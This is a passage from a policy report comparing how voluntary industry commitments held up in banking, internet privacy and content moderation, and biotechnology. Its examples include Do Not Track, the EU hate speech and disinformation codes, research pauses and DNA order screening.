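The immediate practical change was that the four banks no longer had to publish a yearly count of the projects they had reviewed under the principles. They also lost their say in future revisions. They could still carry out the same reviews, and they said they would keep their own environmental and social policies. Large project loans usually involve several banks, and if any of those banks is still a member, the borrower still has to meet the principles' requirements.

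The departures probably mattered most for loans in which no other member took part. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the four banks have relaxed their standards on those loans, partly because the banks have stopped publishing the figures that would help.

| Commitment | Start | First material weakening | End | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | 2021 | April 2025, when its duties became recommendations | October 2025 | Abandoned | Global Trade Review; Bloomberg |
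| Consolidated Supervised Entities programme | 2004 | None clearly identified | September 2008 | Abandoned; surviving banks moved to compulsory supervision | SEC Office of Inspector General; SEC |
| Takeover code | 1968 | None identified | 2006 | Converted into law while working | Companies Act 2006 |
| Bankers' association's running of Libor | 1986 | 2012, when false submissions became public; they began by 2005 | 2013 | Converted into law after a scandal | Wheatley Review; Financial Services Act 2012 |
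| Equator Principles | 2003 | None identified | None | Still running; four large US banks left in 2024 | Equator Principles Association |

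## Internet platforms: privacy promises and content codes

The Equator Principles still had about 130 members after four large American banks left. The American internet industry's first privacy programmes had much less support, and most of them closed or stopped working within a few years.

### Eight privacy programmes

*Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) traces eight American privacy programmes that began between 1997 and 2000. Industry ran five, the federal government had a role in two, and companies, academics and privacy groups developed the other one together.

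| Programme | Began | Position in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | 1997 | Closed in 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | Dormant since about 2001 |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 1998 | Stopped taking applications in 2007, then disappeared |
| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999 | Shrank to two members, then revived in 2008 |
| Privacy Leadership Initiative | 2000 | Closed in 2002 |
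| Safe harbours under the children's privacy law | 1998 | Running |
| US-EU Safe Harbor | 2000 | Running, with poor compliance |
| Platform for Privacy Preferences | 2000 | In use, with many errors |

Three of the five industry programmes had closed, after about two, four and nine years. The Online Privacy Alliance still had a website but had reported no substantive activity for a decade. None of the three programmes with outside involvement had closed, but two worked badly. The Platform for Privacy Preferences let a browser read a website's privacy policy and block cookies the user would object to. A 2010 study found errors in about a third of the 33,000 sites it examined, and nearly all the invalid policies got past the default blocking in Microsoft's browser. The Safe Harbor let American companies receive Europeans' personal data if they certified their own compliance with a set of privacy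 standards. The EU's highest court struck it down in 2015.

Gellman and Dixon argue that industry set up these programmes to avoid legislation and lost interest once the threat had passed. The dates mostly fit. The Privacy Leadership Initiative began in June 2000, just after the FTC had asked Congress for a privacy law, and promised a $30 million to $40 million campaign. In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman said it was too soon for such a law, and by mid-2002 the initiative had handed its work to other groups. The RSPB found that voluntary schemes did better under outside pressure, and this history suggests the pressure has to continue.

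The dot-com crash, which happened in the same years, is another possible explanation. Companies short of money had good reason to stop paying for privacy programmes whether or not they feared Congress. The BBBOnline seal also fits the argument poorly. It was the most demanding of the five, with outside verification and a complaints procedure, yet it lasted at least five years longer than the three that faded in 2001 and 2002. Only 244 companies had joined by 2000, and Gellman and Dixon suspect that the seal's requirements put others off.

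Dixon runs the World Privacy Forum, the consumer privacy group that published the history, which compares the programmes to a Potemkin village. The history says it takes no position on whether legislation would be better, but it counts the disappearance of any programme as a failure, which would include a programme that closed because a good law replaced it.

### The data sellers' principles

That rule matters for the Individual Reference Services Group, whose members sold information used to identify and find people. Their customers included police forces, lawyers, journalists and private detectives. Much of the information came from credit headers, the part of a credit report that gives name, address, birth date and Social Security number. After three senators asked the FTC in 1996 to study the business, 14 companies, including Equifax, Experian and LexisNexis, formed the group. Its *Individual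 Reference Services Industry Principles* (1997) set common rules and gave members up to a year to carry out some of them.

The FTC praised the rules in a report to Congress. Members could not distribute Social Security numbers, birth dates or mothers' maiden names from non-public sources to the general public. An outside reviewer had to check each member every year, and the group was supposed to publish the results. Members that supplied information had to stop selling it to companies that broke the rules. This gave the group more power than most trade associations have, because look-up services bought their credit headers from the same few credit bureaus. A service that sold Social Security numbers to anyone who asked could in principle lose its supply.

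The FTC recommended giving the rules a chance, although the rules did not let people check the public records that members held about them. Gellman and Dixon found signs that some members had undergone the yearly reviews, but they found no review reports on the group's website.

In September 2001 the group closed, saying the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 banking law that included privacy rules, now covered the same information. Gellman and Dixon call this explanation deceptive. They say the Act applied to financial institutions, not the group's members, and was already almost two years old. Citing unnamed reports from the time, they say the members no longer felt threatened by regulation and no longer wanted to pay for the group.

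The group's explanation was better than they allow. The group and one of its members, Trans Union, had sued to overturn the regulations under the Act in *Individual Reference Services Group, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2001). The judge ruled against them in April 2001 and found that Trans Union was a "financial institution" under the Act. An appeal court agreed the following year, according to the FTC. The age of the Act is also a weak objection, because companies did not have to comply fully with the regulations until July 2001, two months before the group closed. From then on, credit bureaus could not sell the credit headers of people who had told their banks not to share their information (Lewis, 2001, *For privacy, opt out*).

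However, the Act replaced only part of what the group had promised. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later found that the Act covered data resellers only when the information came from or went to a financial institution. The Act also protected people who opted out, whereas the group's rules had kept everyone's non-public Social Security numbers from the general public. The closure is therefore best classed as a partial conversion into law, which the group had gone to court to stop.

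### An advertising code that nearly disappeared

Online advertisers formed the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) in November 1999, at a government workshop on how they tracked people across websites. In July 2000 its members agreed to tell people about the tracking, let them opt out, and get their consent before attaching names to browsing records already collected anonymously. The FTC (2000) applauded the principles but asked Congress for a law to cover advertisers outside the group.

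The opt-out worked badly. A person's choice not to be targeted was recorded in a cookie, a small file in the browser that the advertiser could read. Anyone who later deleted their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted the opt-out, so advertisers could target them again. The opt-out also had no effect on newer tracking methods that worked without ordinary cookies.

Membership of the NAI fell quickly. The World Privacy Forum's *The National Advertising Initiative* used archived web pages to count 12 members in November 2000, five a year later, and two in 2002 and 2003. In 2002 the NAI also created associate members, who did not have to follow the principles and who outnumbered full members in 2005 and 2006. TRUSTe, the organisation responsible for enforcing the principles, was an associate member in 2005, and in 2006 it stopped reporting separately on complaints about the NAI.

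Fading political pressure probably explains some of the collapse, but so does the dot-com crash. Three of the eight companies that launched the initiative (AdForce, AdKnowledge and Engage) had the same parent company by 2000, and the owner of a fourth, MatchLogic, went bankrupt in 2001. The NAI would have lost several members even if Congress had stayed interested.

It is also unclear how much of the industry ever belonged. An FTC official said in 2000 that members made up over 90 percent of network advertising. One of the FTC's commissioners objected that the agency could neither define nor identify the other 10 percent. The World Privacy Forum doubts that members were ever a majority of the broader group of companies that target advertisements by people's behaviour. An industry consultant said in 2007 that there were at least 50 such companies and about ten full members.

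The FTC returned to the subject in 2007, and several companies joined the NAI or said they would. The NAI abolished the associate class that year and published new principles in 2008. Its 2011 compliance review covered 60 companies. When Gellman criticised that review, the NAI replied in *Room for Everyone at the Table* that only two companies had ever withdrawn. That claim is hard to reconcile with the archived lists, unless the NAI was counting only from its revival or leaving out companies that had merged, closed or let their membership lapse. The NAI also said that it had never claimed to conduct annual audits and that its own lawyers' reviews were better in many ways, although in 2000 its members had promised enforcement by an independent body.

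The revived code lasted much longer than the original, but this is consistent with Gellman and Dixon's argument because regulatory pressure continued. California passed a general privacy law in 2018, and other states followed. The NAI paused enforcement of its code on 1 July 2023 to write guidelines closer to the state laws. In March 2025 it replaced the code with a framework meant to help companies understand existing law "rather than impose additional restrictions" (NAI, 2025).

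MediaPost's *NAI Scraps Privacy Code, Offers Framework Instead* reports that every version of the code since 2000 had broadly required members to let people opt out of targeted advertising. Under the framework, members have to offer an opt-out only where a law requires it. Nineteen states had general privacy laws by then, but the laws in Tennessee, Iowa and Indiana did not appear to give people the right to refuse targeting based on data that isn't linked to their identity. Californians therefore still have a legal right to opt out, but people in Tennessee may have lost the industry's promise without gaining a legal right to replace it.

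The NAI shut down its own opt-out tools on 15 September 2025 and now directs people to another industry group's tools, according to Loeb & Loeb's *The NAI Sunsets Its Legacy Opt-Out Tools* (2025). The organisation is still active and reported more than 70 privacy reviews of members in the framework's first cycle (NAI, 2026). Judged only by whether the organisation survived, the commitment has lasted 26 years, but most of the members bound by its central duty left within two years, and the NAI dropped that duty after 25.

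### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was supposed to fix the opt-out cookie's main weakness by putting the choice in the browser's settings. When a user switched it on, the browser added a line, "DNT: 1", to every request for a web page, image or advertisement, asking the recipient not to track the user. Deleting cookies did not affect the setting, and it covered every website.

But the signal didn't block anything. An advertising company's server received it along with the usual cookie and could record the visit anyway. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a group to agree on how the signal should work and what companies should do about it. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) set out practices to which a server "may claim adherence". Only companies that claimed to follow these practices had made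 a promise, and the FTC could bring a deception case against any that broke it.

Browser makers adopted the signal quickly. According to LWN, a technology news site, Microsoft added it in March 2011, Apple in April 2011 and Google in November 2012. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, promised at a White House event that its members would respect the choices users made in their browsers.

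That promise depended on few people using the signal. If a tenth of users switched it on, an advertiser that honoured it could still target the other nine-tenths. But in mid-2012 Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer, then one of the most popular browsers, would send the signal by default. Advertisers that honoured it would then have been unable to target a large part of their audience. In October the alliance said its members did not have to respect signals that a browser maker had switched on. It argued that a default setting showed Microsoft's choice, not the user's. This was a reasonable objection, but servers had no reliable way to tell whether the user or the browser maker had switched the signal on.

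The W3C group also could not agree on what tracking meant. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting most data about people who sent the signal. Advertisers wanted to stop only targeted advertisements and keep collecting data to measure audiences and detect fraud. In 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance left the talks, and so did the group's co-chair, Peter Swire, who doubted that the remaining members would succeed, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*. A few large companies had honoured the signal on their own, but Yahoo stopped in 2014 and Twitter in 2017.

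By 2018 all the major browsers offered the Do Not Track setting, as the W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) noted, so the half of the system that required nothing of advertisers was complete. The W3C group closed on 17 January 2019. The final version of the specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, attributes the closure to a lack of deployment and no sign that more was planned. Apple removed the setting from Safari in February 2019.

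The signal could even make people slightly easier to track. Websites can identify a browser by its combination of settings, known as its fingerprint, and the University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) lists the Do Not Track setting among those they can use. If only one visitor in ten sends the signal, a tracker that receives it can rule out the other 90% of visitors.

A later signal, Global Privacy Control, uses nearly the same technique, but California requires companies to treat it as a request not to sell or share a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly about ignoring the signal. The NAI released its own browser extension for sending it in 2025. Do Not Track still counts as abandoned, because no such law replaced it when the group closed and most states still don't have one. The comparison suggests that Do Not Track failed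 mainly because companies could ignore it, and much less because of any technical fault.

### The hate speech code

In Europe, platforms negotiated their promises with the European Commission, which could propose legislation if they failed. On 31 May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code on illegal hate speech. They promised to review most valid removal requests within 24 hours and to take down whatever broke the law or their own rules. Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn and others joined later.

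The Commission tested the promise by having organisations across the EU report posts over several weeks and record what the companies did.

| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The companies missed their target in the first test and met it comfortably a year later. Between the two tests, Germany decided that they were too slow and passed a law requiring large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours, with fines of up to €50 million. The code alone may therefore explain little of the improvement. Performance had slipped by 2022, but the organisations ran that test several months before Elon Musk bought Twitter, so the change of ownership was not the reason. The companies still reviewed 64 percent of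 reports on time, which met their promise to review "the majority".

The removal rate is harder to interpret. A platform that leaves up a third of the reported posts might be neglecting its promise, or those posts might be legal. The tests also ran for only a few weeks at a time and used reports from organisations that the companies often knew.

### The disinformation code

The commitments in the disinformation code were less definite, because most disinformation is legal and platforms could not simply promise to remove it. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla promised to cut the advertising income of sites that spread it, label political advertisements, act against fake accounts and help researchers. The Commission's 2020 review found that companies applied the code unevenly and lacked shared definitions and measures of success.

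A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories and 44 commitments, broken down into 128 measures. It added commitments to report regularly and, for platforms, to make more use of fact-checkers. But each signatory chose which commitments to accept, so no company had promised everything in the code.

Twitter signed that version four months before Musk took over. In February 2023 the Commission criticised Twitter's first report for lacking data and information about its work with fact-checkers. Twitter left the code in May. The EU commissioner Thierry Breton wrote, "You can run but you can't hide," and pointed out that the Digital Services Act would soon bind the company anyway. That law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, and allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

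Breton was partly right. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data and for failing to keep a proper public archive of advertisements. The code had covered both subjects, and the Act made them legal duties for the largest platforms. The Act did not specifically require fact-checking, so X could drop that part of the code without breaking a specific rule.

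The joint code survived one departure, but other companies also cut back their commitments just before it gained legal weight. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube's ranking, and would withdraw from all of the code's fact-checking commitments. Democracy Reporting International, a research group in Berlin, calculated that the large platforms had dropped nearly a third of the measures they accepted in 2022. A company that breaks a vague promise risks some bad publicity, but when auditors and a regulator will check its promises, it has a reason to sign only those it expects to keep.

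### What legal force the codes have now

The Commission brought a revised hate speech code under the Digital Services Act on 20 January 2025. Its signatories, which include X, now promise to make their best efforts to review at least two-thirds of reports from the monitoring organisations within 24 hours. The Commission did the same with the disinformation code in February, and that code took effect under the Act on 1 July.

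Signing is still voluntary, but following a code is now a recognised way for the largest platforms to show that they have reduced the risks covered by the Act. The EU's code for general-purpose AI has a similar design. Independent auditors must check every year whether the largest platforms have kept the commitments they signed. If a platform refuses to take part without a proper explanation, the Commission can consider this when deciding whether the platform has broken the law.

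Breaking a code is not automatically illegal, though. A platform that takes three days to review a report misses the 24-hour target, but the Act only requires decisions to be timely. The hate speech code therefore counts as partly converted after almost nine years, and the disinformation code after less than seven. Counting them as fully converted would make the law look stricter than it is and hide the commitments that platforms dropped along the way.

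### Meta's fact-checkers

Facebook, now part of Meta, also made a promise on its own when it set up a fact-checking programme in December 2016, after heavy criticism over false stories during that year's American presidential election. Outside organisations, including the Associated Press and PolitiFact, rated the accuracy of posts. Facebook put warnings on false posts and showed them to fewer people. The fact-checkers could not remove posts, and the programme exempted politicians' own statements.

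On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Several of the fact-checkers said they had received no warning. The US programme stopped in April, after just over eight years. Meta could end it alone, whereas the Net-Zero Banking Alliance needed a vote of its member banks to disband.

Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. The announcement came less than two weeks before the return to office of Donald Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg with prison. Asked whether Meta was responding to those threats, Trump said "probably". No one can separate Zuckerberg's political convictions from his interest in pleasing the new government, but the timing resembles that of the American banks' departures from their climate alliance a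 few weeks earlier.

Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, a system copied from X in which users write corrections. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful, which gives some protection against bias but can delay or prevent corrections on divisive subjects. Meta also said it would not penalise posts with notes by showing them to fewer people. It therefore kept a way of adding context but dropped the duty to limit the spread of false posts, so the American programme counts as abandoned.

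Meta said at the time that it had no immediate plans to end fact-checking outside the United States. European law did not require it to employ fact-checkers, but before ending fact-checking in the EU, Meta would have had to consider the effect on its duties to assess and reduce risk. That gave it a reason to be more cautious there.

| Commitment | Start | First material weakening | End | Outcome | Source |
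|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | 1997 | None clearly identified | September 2001 | Partly converted into law | Gellman and Dixon; U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia; GAO |
| Network Advertising Initiative's code | 2000 | 2002, when companies could join without following it | March 2025 | Partly converted into state law; the organisation is still running | World Privacy Forum; MediaPost |
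| Do Not Track | 2011 | October 2012, when advertisers narrowed their promise to honour it | January 2019 | Abandoned; some states later made a similar signal binding | W3C; Digital Advertising Alliance |
| EU hate speech code | 2016 | None clearly identified; companies missed the first target, then met it | January 2025, as a purely voluntary code | Partly converted into law | European Commission |
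| EU disinformation code | 2018 | January 2025, when platforms dropped commitments | July 2025, as a purely voluntary code | Partly converted into law | European Commission; Democracy Reporting International |
| Meta's US fact-checking programme | 2016 | None identified before its end | April 2025 | Abandoned | Meta |

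## Biotechnology: research pauses and DNA order screening

In 1974, biologists jointly promised to stop some genetic experiments until a meeting could review the promise, and they kept it until the meeting took place. Biologists have made several similar promises since. In 2009, the largest makers of synthetic DNA promised to check their orders for dangerous sequences, which is the closest thing biotechnology has to an industry safety pledge.

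### The recombinant DNA pause

By 1973 scientists could insert a gene from one organism into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. They called the result recombinant DNA. They mostly used the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some worried that an altered strain could escape and make people ill. Biochemists did much of this early work, and *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that they had less experience managing biological risks than microbiologists did.

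On 26 July 1974, a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* and two other journals, asking scientists everywhere to hold off on only two types of experiment. The first was giving bacteria new resistance to an antibiotic or a new ability to make a toxin. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the letter also warned that joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids should "not be undertaken lightly", but did not ask anyone to stop.

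Scientists made this promise without the backing of a funder or company. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique and so were restricting their own work. There is no well-known case of anyone breaking the pause.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that containment should be part of an experiment's design and should match the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed a more secure laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. Most of the deferred work could then resume, but the participants thought a few experiments were still too dangerous to do. *Trust in Science* describes the ban as partially lifted at Asilomar.

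In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security and prohibited several kinds of experiment, including some that the 1974 letter had covered. Researchers with NIH money had to comply or risk losing their grants, and other federal agencies soon applied the guidelines to their own grantees. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, working on the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

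Private companies were exempt from the NIH guidelines because they didn't depend on federal grants. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered everyone, but passed none. A few places acted alone, such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, which made the guidelines binding on anyone working in the city. Elsewhere, companies promised to comply voluntarily. From 1979 the NIH reviewed companies' requests to grow cultures above the guidelines' ten-litre limit, which was too small for manufacturing products such as insulin. In 1980 it added a formal procedure that let companies submit projects without revealing trade secrets. But it couldn't fine a company or shut down its laboratory for ignoring the guidelines.

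The NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated that the weakened bacteria were unlikely to harm anyone. A revision in late 1978 exempted many experiments, and by 1982 the NIH had replaced the outright prohibitions with case-by-case review. David Baltimore, one of the 1974 signatories, had proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary, but the NIH kept them compulsory for its grantees, and the guidelines are still in force. Decades of experience have mostly supported the decision to relax the rules, although scientists and companies stood to gain from it and their reassurances deserved some suspicion at the time.

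The pause lasted seven months and counts as fulfilled, because it was meant to last only until scientists had met and assessed the risks. The containment rules that followed were a separate commitment. Within 16 months they became binding, but only on federally funded researchers.

### The bird flu pause

The second pause began with a dispute over publication. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each submitted a paper on versions of the virus they had altered to spread between mammals. A US government advisory board asked the journals to withhold details. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results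 in this way.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the signatories agreed not to do research that produced H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, or experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. They could continue other flu research, including work on vaccines and surveillance. Scientists again made the promise themselves, but this time they were under heavy public criticism and defending the research as safe and important.

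Sixty days was far too short for governments to agree on conditions for the work, and the researchers extended the pause. After about ten months, three leading researchers called for it to end. In January 2013, all 39 original signatories and one more declared it over, arguing that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others nearly had. Researchers who worked in the United States or had American funding still had to wait for a decision from the US government.

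The pause can be classed as fulfilled, since the researchers ended it openly after keeping it for six times as long as they had announced. Most of the weakened commitments in banking and on internet platforms went the opposite way. Classing the pause as fulfilled is slightly generous, because the researchers themselves judged that the conditions had been met when they wanted to resume their work, and no outside body had to agree.

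The American government followed with funding rules. In February 2013 the health department began requiring an extra review before it would pay for experiments of this kind. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for research that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked privately funded scientists to pause voluntarily. That pause lasted just over three years, until the government introduced a new review process in December 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for such "dangerous" research while officials wrote a stricter policy. The scientists' earlier pause had given officials time to write the first rules, but it settled very little about what the rules should be.

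Both pauses took effect immediately, covered a short list of experiments, and had a foreseeable end, which made them easier to keep than the AI companies' pause pledges are likely to be.

### How DNA makers check their orders

Companies that sell synthetic DNA make sequences to order and post them to customers. In June 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a small, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London. That summer seven companies formed a group to coordinate their security checks. They also wanted to influence regulation, because they disliked a 2004 American law on smallpox whose loose wording might have covered the vaccine. The group depended on volunteers and became inactive, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

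In 2009 the industry nearly adopted a weaker standard. A group of German companies had drafted a code that required a human expert to examine suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then proposed a faster and cheaper check that used only software to compare orders with a continually updated list of worrying sequences. Critics pointed out that this was less thorough than what many companies were already doing, and the proposal's backers withdrew it by September.

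Two months later, on 19 November 2009, the same two manufacturers and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Each member agreed to screen both the order and the customer under a common protocol that included human review.

Software compares the order's full sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins, and with at least one large public database of known genes. It also translates the DNA into protein, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein and comparing only the DNA could miss a match. In the minority of orders where the software finds a worrying match, an expert reviews the match and then accepts the order, refuses it, or asks for more information about the customer.

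Every customer must give a name, institution, address and contact details, which the company checks against government lists of people and organisations it may not supply. Anyone who orders a regulated sequence must also explain its purpose, and the company must verify the customer independently. Since 2017 members have promised to supply such sequences only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories. They keep their screening records for eight years.

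Expert review is expensive, so the screening commitment becomes more burdensome as the price of DNA keeps falling. A $50 review, for example, would be 5 percent of a $1,000 order but half of a $100 one. Even so, the consortium has revised its protocol mainly by adding to it. The 2017 version required yearly updates to the database of regulated pathogens, a 2020 revision recommended screening large mixed batches of short DNA strands, and the 2024 version followed new American government standards. None of these changes appears to have materially weakened the protocol.

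Enforcement is the protocol's weak point. When a company joins, it must show that it can screen orders, but the consortium does not require another test afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). As in the early years of Responsible Care, outsiders must largely trust that members still comply.

### How much of the market the promise covers

The consortium's five founders held about 80 percent of the market for synthetic DNA, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* later put the consortium's share of the industry at roughly 80 percent too. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (February 2026) describes its share of worldwide capacity only as "the majority", which may reflect caution rather than a decline in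 share.

These are shares of production, and the share of companies is much lower. The consortium had 23 members in 2022. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 known providers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the rest may screen without advertising it. But for this danger the number of companies matters more than their size, because one careless supplier could be enough. The consortium would also do badly on the RSPB's measure of uptake, which counts firms.

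Membership in the consortium also does not guarantee that screening works. In a test published in May 2024, 36 of 38 companies supplied DNA from which a skilled person could have reconstructed the 1918 flu virus. Twelve of the companies belonged to the consortium. It replied that its members had screened the orders correctly and that the test was misleading, because the companies knew the orders came from people connected with well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This is a fair objection to the idea that anyone could have bought the same DNA, but it is less reassuring about the protocol, since a check that members carried out correctly still let the material through.

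A second test, published in October 2025, found that some screening software missed dangerous proteins redesigned with AI. Several suppliers and software makers took part in the research, and after they updated the software it caught all but 3 percent. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) concede that screening could become less reliable than they had hoped as the technology changes, even though they work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that promotes screening. If that happens, companies could keep their promise in full while it protected people less each year.

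### Screening becomes a condition of funding

The American government first issued guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, and some in the industry thought it set a lower standard than they already followed. That guidance and a broader version in 2023 were both voluntary. In 2024 the White House required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. The rule was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days.

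The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, no general American rule required companies to screen their orders, although selling certain regulated sequences to an unauthorised customer was still illegal. Epstein and colleagues found that researchers were confused about which guidelines applied. The consortium's voluntary protocol remained in place throughout, outlasting the rule meant to make it compulsory.

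The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarizes its main requirements. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. It must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory must refuse jobs that verified software has not approved.

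The policy's penalties are much stronger than the consortium's. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Government testers will also try to get dangerous orders past suppliers, which addresses the consortium's lack of retesting. But the policy will not take full effect until October 2027, a future president can revise it, and the testing depends on money that Congress may not provide.

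The policy does not bind buyers without federal money, the same gap the NIH guidelines had 50 years earlier. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about 25 percent of American human pathogen research has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress would close the gap by requiring all suppliers to screen. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one in January 2026, and the other reached a House committee at the end of August.

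Major American DNA makers support a law requiring screening because they already pay for it and have to compete with suppliers that don't. European appliance makers asked for binding standards in 2007 for much the same reason. A screening law would also burden smaller competitors more than large ones. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) count this as a risk of regulating.

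Few other governments require screening. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a binding law in December 2025, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. A bill in New Zealand has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetic modification. China has no national policy, although some of its largest DNA makers, including BGI, belong to the consortium. The consortium's promise therefore counts as still in effect, and the United States is partly converting it into a requirement.

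### The 14-day limit on embryos

Scientists made two promises about human embryos without industry backing. The first limits how long researchers may grow an embryo in the laboratory. A US ethics committee proposed a limit of 14 days in 1979, and a British committee did the same in 1984. At about that age, the embryo can no longer split into twins, and it forms the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the start of the body's layout. Britain made the limit law in 1990. The International Society for Stem Cell Research included it in its first guidelines in 2006, extending it as a professional norm to scientists in countries without such a law.

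For most of its history, the 14-day limit did not restrict researchers, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. It began to prevent experiments that scientists could do and wanted to do in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York reached 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule.

The society relaxed the limit in May 2021, five years later. It removed longer culture from its list of prohibited research and suggested that each country discuss the question publicly. If the public broadly agreed and local law allowed it, a specialist committee could then consider individual proposals. This was a material weakening because a committee could now waive what had been a flat prohibition, though scientists still needed its approval. The legal limit did not change in countries such as Britain.

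The society's limit lasted 15 years from 2006 before it weakened, but it constrained research for only the last five. The five-year figure is a better measure of how firmly scientists held to the limit. The same choice of starting date arises for any safety promise whose conditions have not yet occurred.

### Heritable gene editing

Edits to an embryo's genes can pass to the resulting person's children. By 2015, the CRISPR technique had made such edits much easier. That March, a group of scientists including Berg and Baltimore urged their colleagues not to attempt them in patients. In December, an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to the practice. The summit said laboratory research on embryos could continue.

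*Trust in Science* compares this process with the one in the 1970s, when informal discussions also led to a published letter and then a larger conference. But the 1974 pause was due for review at a particular meeting, while the call for restraint on gene editing had no end date and no body to decide when its conditions had been met.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known about his plans and had not made them public, so the norm had failed to produce a public warning as well as to prevent the births. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

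The breach counts as a material weakening, but its effect was very different from that of Seagram's breach of the distillers' advertising ban. That ban soon collapsed. Seagram's competitors stood to lose sales by staying off television, whereas other scientists gained nothing by copying He and had good reason to distance themselves from him. In 2023, a third international summit repeated that heritable editing was unacceptable for the time being.

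Commercial interest could change that. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to research whether heritable editing can be made safe. It has promised not to use the technique unless the research shows that it is safe. The scientists had also asked for broad public agreement, which Preventive's promise does not include.

| Commitment | Start | First material weakening | End | Outcome | Source |
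|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause (scientists) | July 1974 | None identified | February 1975 | Fulfilled; containment rules bound federally funded researchers from 1976 | *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*; *Trust in Science* |
| H5N1 research pause (scientists) | January 2012 | None identified | January 2013 | Fulfilled; extra review for US funding followed | *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* |
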